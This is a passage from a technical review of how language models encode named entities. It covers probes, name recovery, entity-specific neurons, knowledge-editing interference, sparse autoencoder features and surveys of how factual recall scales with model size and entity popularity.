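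A successful linear map may not be specific to its relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied maps fitted for one relation to the subjects of others. They found that the maps extract broad properties such as "country of X", where X can be a capital city or a dish. As with coordinates, such a map can succeed by reading what an entity shares with many others. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different test and found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. Another method might therefore give thresholds other than 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

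### Recovering the name itself

The Entity Lens tests identity more directly, because a full name cannot be reconstructed from shared properties alone. Morand and colleagues take the vector at a name's last token and insert it at the model's input, together with a second vector that acts as an instruction to write out the name. They train one instruction vector for each layer and leave the model unchanged. Each instruction vector has to work for every name, so it cannot store the names itself.

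When the team replaced the names with random three-token sequences, the best success rate fell from about 65% to 9%, so the models process names differently from arbitrary text. Success rose with size among the Pythia models. But Phi-2 did about as well as Pythia 6.9B with less than half the parameters, so better training can make up for a smaller size.

Frequency in the training data affected success more than the number of tokens in a name. Many failures preserved part of the meaning. For example, Phi-2 turned "Guenther Huber" into "Peter Huber" and Roberto Mancini into Carlo Mazzone, another Italian football figure. It also turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", which counts as an error even though both names refer to the same city. The test therefore underestimates how often a vector identifies the right entity. The test did not score categories such as person, place and organisation separately,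 although the dataset has labels for them.

The models' own vectors do not contain enough information about spelling to reproduce rare names, but this is probably not for lack of room. Morand and colleagues trained artificial vectors that made a model write out almost any name of reasonable length. Recovering a name is also different from recovering facts about the entity. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made it easier to recover the name but harder to recover facts, such as the country a landmark is in.

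Morand and colleagues report that when the test lets the model copy from the surrounding text, the high success rate extends to names that were not in the training data. Copying requires the model to recognise where a name starts and ends, but not to have any stored knowledge of the entity.

### Information without an answer

A model may also encode a name that it fails to produce. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested this in three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini), using 200 everyday objects rather than named entities. For each object, the models read a description that omitted its name, followed by "This object is called". The study compared the resulting activation with the activations for the correct name and for ten other names of similar familiarity and length.

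Each answer scored one divided by the correct name's rank, so first place counted as 1 and second place as 0.5, and these scores were averaged. Guessing gives an average of 0.27. At their best layers, the three models averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91, so the description alone had produced a representation close to the name's own.

Each model failed to name some objects but could pick out their descriptions from four options. This happened with 65 objects for Qwen, 33 for SmolLM2 and 39 for Phi-3. The similarity scores of these objects did not differ significantly from those of comparable objects that the model could name. Cárdenas Piepereit also copied the activations of each description into a prompt that contained no information about the object. This made the correct name more likely, but the boost was roughly 5 to 12 times smaller for the objects that the model had failed to name, which suggests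 that information about their names was present but weaker.

The result depends on the method. Copying the activations of a whole description is similar to giving the model the description itself. Copying only the last activation from halfway through the network had almost no effect, and when prompted to put that activation into words, the model did little better than chance.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of model size. SmolLM2 named 148 objects and the larger Phi-3 named 138, but the models come from different families, and Phi-3 ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that small models may represent an object and its name in overlapping directions, while larger models use more separate ones, and proposes testing this within one family at about 7, 14 and 70 billion parameters. If partial encoding of names is also common for people and places, comparing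 models only by their answers will exaggerate how much less the smaller ones encode.

### Amount, simplicity and depth

The evidence that larger models encode more about entities is fairly strong, because probe accuracy and name recovery both rise with size in the Pythia family, where the training data is constant. It is much less clear whether larger models also encode this information more simply. Gurnee and Tegmark compared their linear probes with small neural networks, which can read more complicated patterns. If larger models encoded entities more simply, the neural probes' advantage should shrink with model size, but these probes had no consistent advantage even at 7B. For world places, they raised $R^2$ by 0.016 in the 7B model and 0.015 in the 70B model. Coordinates therefore seem to be encoded about equally linearly at both sizes, so the main evidence for simpler encoding is the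 three thresholds of Merullo and colleagues.

The relative depth at which entity information becomes readable changes little with scale. In every model size Gurnee and Tegmark tested, probe accuracy improved through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Halfway is layer 16 in Llama-2 7B and layer 40 in the 70B model, so the larger model spreads the same process over more layers. Names were also easiest to recover from the middle layers in both the Pythia and Phi families.

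Other information appears in earlier layers. *ToMMeR* (2025) trained a small probe to detect where names occur in a text and found the signal in the first layers of Llama-3.2-1B, with little change in later layers. In the clustering study by Sakata and colleagues, entities were most separate about a fifth of the way through the network. The models therefore seem to detect a name first, then identify the entity, and keep adding facts about it until about the middle layers.

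## Studies of neurons and weights: whether entities get their own parameters

A linear probe can use every number in an activation vector, so its success doesn't show whether particular neurons are dedicated to an entity. Researchers have looked for such neurons by limiting how many neurons a probe can use and by switching neurons off. They have also edited the weights that store one fact and checked which other facts change. Most of these studies report that specialisation increases with model size, but several of their measures could improve with size even if entities were no better separated.

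### How many neurons a property needs

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes limited to a fixed number of neurons, from 256 down to one. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as a probe with 256, the property has something close to its own neuron. The team tested more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The entity properties were facts about people, such as their occupation, their sport and whether they were alive. No name appeared more than three times in a dataset, which kept the probes from relying on a few individuals.

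On average, the larger models represented properties with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by property. Facts about people and programming languages became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew. The concentration of parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and some simple spelling features were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that small models have already learned the common properties, while only larger ones have the capacity to dedicate a neuron to something as rare as a person's sport.

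They also describe an opposing process, feature splitting, in which several specific neurons replace a general one. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and online shouting in all caps. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons. Similarly, a model that replaces an "athlete" neuron with one for each sport tells athletes apart better, but does worse when tested on how well any single neuron identifies athletes.

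Larger models also have an advantage in this test because they have more neurons to choose from. Pythia 70M has 12,288 neurons and Pythia 6.9B has 524,288, so the best match in the larger model is chosen from 43 times as many neurons. Testing on held-out examples guards against a probe that fits its training sample by chance, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

The neurons were often less specific than the probes suggested. Those that picked out athletes in one sport usually responded to any word about that sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Switching off individual neurons had very little effect on the models' ability to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive. Either the model had computed the fact earlier and the neuron only reflected it, or other neurons served the same function.

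When switching off a neuron did have an effect, the effect was smaller in the largest model. Switching off a neuron for French text increased the loss on French by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. In larger models, it may be easier to find a neuron that matches a property, but the model may depend less on any one neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues note that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and can probably identify more people than that. A model can identify many more things than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. The team found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, but adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. A thousand neurons can form 166 million groups of three, although far fewer would be usable because groups that share neurons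 interfere with each other. The weights suggest that such combinations are most common in the first quarter of the layers, where a model also joins the tokens of a name.

### Neurons for single entities

Yona and colleagues, who found the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, searched for a neuron for each of 200 well-known entities. They used prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and measured how far each neuron's activation $z$ at the end of the name departed from its usual level. They then ranked the neurons by

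$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

so that the top neuron was one that responded both strongly and consistently to the entity. For 99% of the entities, it was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

The 200 entities had 197 different top neurons. Japan shared one with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond to the word and not to the entity. The same may be true of the neurons for titles such as *Cars* and *Friends*, since nothing in the prompts indicates the film or the television series. But some of the top neurons responded to both "FBI" and the agency's full name, or to Paris in several scripts, which they could not do if they only recognised one string of letters.

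Suppressing the top neuron damaged recall about its own entity, without wider damage, in 131 of the 200 cases. Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating a neuron could trigger recall. In 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, they replaced the name with "X", gave X the average vector of all the entities, and activated one entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time with the correct neuron and 1.8% of the time with another entity's neuron. However, they chose the activation strength separately for each entity and allowed up to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average. The experiment therefore shows that the neuron can trigger recall, but not that it does so at ordinary strength.

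The other model families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities recalled by activating neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show an effect of size. The models still differed greatly in how much they relied on single neurons. Further training to follow instructions, by contrast, left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B.

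### Switching off groups of neurons

Most entities probably depend on groups of neurons. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, measured how specialised these groups are in 20 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose 525 Wikipedia articles, mostly about particular people, places, events and works, and had GPT-4o write ten multiple-choice questions about each.

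For each article, the team recorded the average activation of every neuron on the ten questions and on 50 questions about five unrelated articles. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the difference between the two averages and set the top 10% to zero, leaving the first five layers intact. They then asked all the questions again and calculated a parameter specialisation score:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{|A_{\text{unrelated}} - A_{\text{concept}}|}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

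Here $A_{\text{unrelated}}$ and $A_{\text{concept}}$ are the model's accuracies after the neurons are switched off, and $A_{\text{before}}$ is its original accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on unrelated questions and to 40% on questions about the article, its score is (0.60 − 0.40)/0.80 = 0.25. The team repeated the procedure for 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the neurons and averaged the five scores.

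Across the 20 models, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the questions. This is weak evidence about size, because the models come from different families and years, and many of them have about 7 billion parameters. The more recent models tended to have both higher scores and higher accuracy, which could reflect better data or longer training. Two comparisons within a generation isolate size better:

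| Model | Accuracy | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.61 | 0.019 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 0.61 | 0.044 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.73 | 0.075 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.82 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 2 2B | – | 0.057 |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 0.138 |

The score rises almost tenfold from the smallest to the largest Qwen1.5 model. A very small part of this increase is built into the measure, because a model that guesses among four options still gets 25%, which limits how far accuracy can fall. If unrelated questions were unaffected, the highest possible score would be 0.59 for the smallest model and 0.70 for the largest.

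A more serious problem is that losing up to half of the neurons in most layers may damage small models more than large ones. A model that breaks down completely will guess on every question, so its score will be close to zero however specialised its neurons were. Reporting the two accuracies separately for each model size would show whether this happened.

The specialisation also involves a very large number of neurons. The gap between the two accuracies was widest when roughly a fifth of the neurons were switched off, which would be about 100,000 neurons in a model like Pythia 6.9B. Many of these neurons may serve a whole topic rather than a single entity, because the comparison questions came from unrelated articles. Switching off the neurons for Marie Curie might damage recall about Pierre Curie just as much, and this test would not detect it. The team also selected the neurons with the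 same questions it used for testing, so some may reflect the wording of those questions.

Switching off the 5% to 10% of neurons most closely tied to an article often raised accuracy on unrelated questions above that of the intact model, which suggests that specialised neurons can interfere with other facts.

Training and popularity affect the score even when size is constant. Hong and colleagues examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and found a score near zero up to step 210,000 and clear specialisation only after step 610,000. Accuracy in the early checkpoints was also near zero, well below guessing, so these checkpoints probably failed to answer in the required format, which would hide any specialisation. In Llama-2 7B and Qwen2-7B, the score was higher for articles with more page views, which fits the theoretical prediction that interference affects frequent items less than rare ones.

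To test whether specialisation causes better recall, the team trained two models on web pages about ten popular topics, adjusting different sets of neurons each time:

| Neurons trained | Llama-2 7B accuracy | Llama-2 7B score | Qwen2-7B accuracy | Qwen2-7B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.124 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.110 |
| Most active on the topic | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.133 |
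| All except the most active | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.114 |
| Random selection | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.122 |

Training only the most active neurons gave the highest accuracy and the highest specialisation score in both models. But the experiment controlled only which neurons changed and not how specialised they were, so training the neurons that a model already uses for a topic could have raised both numbers without one causing the other. The differences are also small compared with the reported spreads of 0.1 to 0.3 for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.03 for the Qwen2 specialisation score. The Llama-2 specialisation scores are more than three times those of any model in the size comparison, so they may not be on the same scale.

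### How an edit to one fact disturbs another

Knowledge editing is another way to test whether entities share parameters. If two entities depend on the same weights, editing a fact about one should also affect the other. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked out the size of this effect in *Knowledge in Superposition* for ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing.

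ROME changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP block. The key $k_i$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the edited name. To change the block's output for that key by $\delta_i$ while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible, ROME sets

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{\delta_i\,(C^{-1}k_i)^{\top}}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}$$

The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying the added term by $k_i$ gives exactly $\delta_i$, as intended. Multiplying it by another entity's key $k_j$ gives $p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$, where

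$$p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}$$

An overlap $p$ of 0 means the edit doesn't change the other entity, and an overlap of 1 means it changes both equally.

In the earlier example, Marie Curie's vector is (10, 1) and Pierre's is (10, −1). Without the correction by $C$, their overlap is $(100 - 1)/(100 + 1)$, or 0.98, so almost all of an edit to Marie would carry over to Pierre. The correction discounts whatever a key has in common with most other keys. If the first neuron is strongly active in most text, with an average square of 100, and the second varies independently of it with an average square of 1, the correction divides each product by the matching average. The overlap becomes $(1 - 1)/(1 + 1) = 0$, so the edit does not affect Pierre.

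In the last layers of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, most pairs of keys were nearly orthogonal after this correction but showed no such tendency before it. Hu and colleagues' results therefore concern interference from this kind of edit and do not show that the activations themselves are nearly orthogonal.

The team took 128 facts that all the models completed correctly and calculated the overlap for every pair, in both directions. In layer 0, the overlaps looked progressively cleaner from GPT-2 Small to GPT-J. Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest values for each model, which makes it possible to compare the models with random keys. Random keys in a layer of $n$ neurons have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{n}$:

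| Model | Neurons per layer | Typical overlap of random keys | 20th-highest overlap | Overlaps of 0.90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.61 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 10 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5,120 | 0.014 | 0.35 | 11 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 14 |

Moderate overlaps shrank by more than width alone would explain. From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, the 20th-highest value fell by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for random keys. From GPT-2 Small to GPT-J it fell almost ninefold, compared with 2.3 for random keys, although GPT-J also had different training data. The phones Nokia N70 and Nokia N80, for instance, had an overlap of 0.61 in GPT-2 Small but no longer appear in GPT-J's top 20. At the same time, the number of near-total collisions increased. (Two of them in each model come from the University of Washington, which appears twice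 in the sample.)

### Why some names still collide

The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky collide in all four models. Their overlap is between 0.87 and 0.98 in the GPT-2 models, depending on which man is edited, and 1.00 in GPT-J. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit in layer 0 that made French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. They attribute such collisions to closely related knowledge, in this case that both men were native speakers of Russian.

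The endings of the names offer a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 has no information about earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out the same property in Pythia. Two names that end in the same token must therefore have identical keys in layer 0, whatever information the model stores about them. All seven pairs with an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J end in the same letters or digits. They include the French actor Pierre Trabaud and the writer Patrick Rambaud, as well as Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which come from rival companies but both end in "1". In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP and can add some information about the rest of the name, which would explain why most of its highest overlaps are just below 1.

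These collisions affect edits to layer 0, but they are weak evidence that a model fails to distinguish the two men. Attention brings in the rest of the name by the next layer, and ROME normally edits a later layer.

### What a rise in kurtosis means

For their main result on scale, Hu and colleagues examined eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families and summarised the overlaps in each layer by their kurtosis:

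$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean of } (p - \bar{p})^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (p - \bar{p})^2\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average overlap. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A much higher value means that most overlaps are close to the average while a few are far from it. Kurtosis tended to rise with size in all three families, and the team interpreted this as weaker superposition in larger models.

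That inference is doubtful because kurtosis measures the shape of a distribution, not its width. Doubling every overlap would leave the kurtosis unchanged. Random keys overlap less in larger layers, but the kurtosis of their overlaps is about 3 at any layer size.

A few fixed collisions can also make kurtosis rise with width. 128 facts give 16,256 overlaps, counting both directions. If 14 of them equal 1, as in GPT-J, and the rest are as large as random keys would give, kurtosis is about 610 in a layer of 3,072 neurons and about 1,010 in a layer of 16,384. If the larger model also separated the seven colliding pairs, its kurtosis would drop to 3, which the team would interpret as far more entanglement.

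The same effect may explain why early layers had higher kurtosis than later ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of features in each layer, but shared name endings also cause the most collisions at the start of the network.

Kurtosis is also a poor guide to how much models from different families know. The Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, which would suggest that they store facts with more interference. Yet Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered places and dates much more accurately from Llama-2 than from Pythia.

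Small overlaps add up over many edits. After $n$ edits, the output for an unedited fact has changed by the sum of $p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$ over all $n$ edits. If the edits are unrelated and equally large, and their keys overlap as much as random ones would, this sum is about $\sqrt{n/N}$ times the size of one edit in a layer of $N$ neurons. A thousand edits would then change the output for each unedited fact by about 0.57 times the size of one edit in GPT-2 Small and 0.25 times in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues confirmed that repeated ROME edits gradually made GPT-J forget unrelated facts. They ran this test only on GPT-J, so it doesn't show whether larger models tolerate more edits.

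### Features for people and places in sparse autoencoders

An entity could also have its own direction in the activation space without having its own neuron. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic whose size the company has not published. An autoencoder of this kind rebuilds an activation vector $x$ as

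$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active at once. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest, up to about a third, could contain details about entities that the features miss.

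The team found features for famous people, countries and cities, many of which responded to the same entity in several languages and in images. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with this feature amplified, which kept bringing up the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, rather than merely correlating with the topic.

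However, this feature also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review, warns against naming features after their strongest examples, because most of the text that activates this one has nothing to do with the bridge. If strong activations are rare and weak ones common, a feature can still be a reliable sign of one entity when strongly active and a vague sign of related things when weakly active.

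The size of the autoencoder also affects how specific the features are. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest. In the smallest, the bridge activates a general feature for popular tourist attractions, which the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel also activate. This resembles the feature splitting that Gurnee and colleagues described in neurons, but here the language model stayed the same and the larger autoencoder only represented its activations in finer detail.

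The difference in working features between the autoencoders is smaller than the difference in total features. About 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 65% in the largest. This leaves roughly 1 million working features in the smallest and 12 million in the largest.

A comparison between a small and a large language model can therefore be biased toward either model. Suppose the small model represents 1 million concepts, the large one represents 10 million, and researchers give each an autoencoder with 1 million features. The small model's concepts could each get a feature, but the large model's would have to share, so the large model would look more entangled. If the researchers gave the large model a much bigger autoencoder, they might find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge only in that model, even if both represented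 the bridge equally well. A fair test would train several sizes of autoencoder on each model and compare how quickly features for single entities appear as the autoencoder grows. Differences between the autoencoders may also partly explain why the LessWrong comparison of GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B found many more active features per text in Gemma.

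## Surveys of released models: recall by size and by popularity

Studies of neurons and activations need access to a model's weights, so most cover only a few open models. Testing factual recall takes little more than a list of questions, and one survey has covered 201 models, including closed ones. Such surveys generally find that larger models recall facts about rarer entities. It is harder to tell what this implies about how the models represent those entities.

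### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often each fact appeared in models' training data. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Even on questions with more than 100,000 documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

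The counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant background did best on the rare questions, and so did models that had the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports a related result for three small open models. Adding a training passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy on one set of questions by 4.4 in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. This suggests that the smallest model failed largely because it could not recall the facts rather than because it could not understand the questions.

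Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that training on those documents causes the recall.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern using an entity's Wikipedia popularity instead of document counts. Popularity is a reasonable stand-in because different collections of text cover much the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five collections.

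BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The estimate shows how slowly accuracy rose with model size, but it is a poor forecast because the same fact may appear many more times in a later model's larger training set.

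### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, extends the comparison to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Its 1,400 questions ask for facts that a model can't easily work out, such as the year a museum opened or a computer scientist's research field. Li removed 89 of them as ambiguous or wrong before calculating the current results. Refusals and wrong answers both score zero.

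The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. Li assigned them with the help of six reference models of increasing capability. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The last column shows how much accuracy rises, in percentage points, when the number of parameters increases tenfold:

| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
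|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1,000B) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Li describes accuracy on each tier as an S-shaped curve:

$$T_i(N) = \frac{L_i}{1 + e^{-k_i(\log N - m_i)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_i$ is the highest accuracy the tier can reach, $k_i$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $m_i$ is its midpoint. Rarer facts have a larger $m_i$, so their curve starts to rise at a larger model size. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters answer almost no tier 3 questions correctly, while the largest open models answer up to 97%. On tier 6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1,600 billion parameters, answers 16.5% correctly without extended reasoning. A tenfold increase in size therefore adds little accuracy on facts that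 a model already knows or on facts much too rare for it to recall, and most of the gain comes from the tiers in between.

Some of this neat progression comes from how Li built the test. The tiers depend on which models could answer, and Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. However, the tiers also follow citation counts, an outside measure of prominence. The median researcher has 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7.

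Averaged over the seven tiers, the curves add up to a nearly straight line. With $N$ in billions, it is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.24 + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

where the 0.24 follows from the paper's size estimates. This gives 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for 1,000 billion. The line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.910$).

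Even so, the line is imprecise for any one model. When Li used it to estimate a model's size from its accuracy, the 90% prediction interval spanned a factor of about three in either direction, which corresponds to 8 percentage points of accuracy. Nemotron-70B scores like a model with 490 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, scores like one with 18 billion.

For closed models, the estimates also depend heavily on the scoring rules. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In the LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) removed ambiguous questions, corrected an inconsistency in the scoring, and got 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li acknowledged in reply that the method cannot yet reliably estimate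 the size of closed models, so only the open models, whose sizes are known, give good evidence about scale.

### Total parameters, active parameters and release dates

In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy and the active number explained 41%. This agrees with the training experiments, in which capacity depended mostly on the total. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap looks larger than it is because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so their active counts vary little. In the first version of the data, active parameters were only about 13% worse than total parameters at predicting a model's size.

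Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, not significantly different from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the corresponding gain was about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated Li's test with controls for developer and model family and also found almost no trend. Better training has evidently improved reasoning at a given size much more than recall of rare facts.

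Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found higher accuracy in newer models of similar size. But their multiple-choice questions included the right answer among the options, so a model could score higher without storing additional obscure facts.

### Prominent entities and obscure facts

A model may know one fact about an entity and not another. Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask when it was founded or opened, and grouped the entities by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them:

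| Wikipedia editions | Correct names | Correct years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Names became easier to recall with each increase in prominence, but years did not, although the most prominent group has only 39 questions. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge but few say when it opened. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that, among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the question's entity, or only the answer, did not predict accuracy. A model can therefore represent a famous entity distinctly and still lack a particular fact about it.

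Common names also seem to reduce recall. At similar citation counts, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of those with unusual names. Models may mix up people who share a name, but the citation counts are also least reliable for these people. Li found several profiles that credited a researcher with the citations of a namesake in another field. Such errors overstate a researcher's prominence, which would exaggerate the effect of the name.

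### Scholarly references on 24 topics

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines model size and topic popularity in one formula. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", which has 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32. They used software to compare each reference with bibliographic databases, had a language model judge its relevance, and combined the two results into a quality score from 0 to 1.

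For 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token), the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
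|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A 70-billion-parameter model does about as well on the smaller topic as an 8-billion-parameter model does on the larger topic.

In straight-line fits, quality rises by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in parameters among Llama models, and by 0.08 for every tenfold increase in a topic's literature across all 16 models. At these rates, giving a Llama model ten times the parameters would raise quality as much as making the topic's literature about 600 times as large. But the slopes come from different fits, and the coefficients of the S-shaped formula give a factor of about 1,650 instead.

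The formula explains 60% of the variation in 384 scores, one for each combination of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic adds 18%. Smith and colleagues report higher shares of 74–94% within individual families, but these aren't comparable with the 60% because they come from fitting each model's average score to its size alone, with only three to six models per family. The same method explains 79% of the variation across all 16 models, so restricting the comparison to one family improves the fit less than the contrast with 60% suggests.

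The study tests references and topics, not entities in general. A large literature may also make the task easier because there are more famous works to choose from, regardless of how well a model stores each paper.

Citation counts measure the popularity of individual works more directly. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B base model. Larger models seem able to recall less-cited papers, but these medians pool all topics. If small models succeed mainly on broad topics, where leading papers collect more citations, part of the difference comes from the topics.

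### Evidence for a ceiling

Some studies conclude that scale has limited value for recall. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Scaling* that larger models bring diminishing returns and that there is an upper bound on what a model can retain from training. They tested 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters on 12,671 questions, each in 20 wordings. They predicted accuracy from how often a subject and its answer occur together and how specific that pairing is, since a name that appears in many contexts is a weaker clue to any one fact.

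Even for the facts with the highest predicted recall, accuracy reached only 53% in the largest BLOOM model, 59% in Pythia 12B and 63% in a 13-billion-parameter model that the team trained. An earlier version of *Beyond Scaling* (2025) reported a limit of about 80%, so the exact limit is uncertain.

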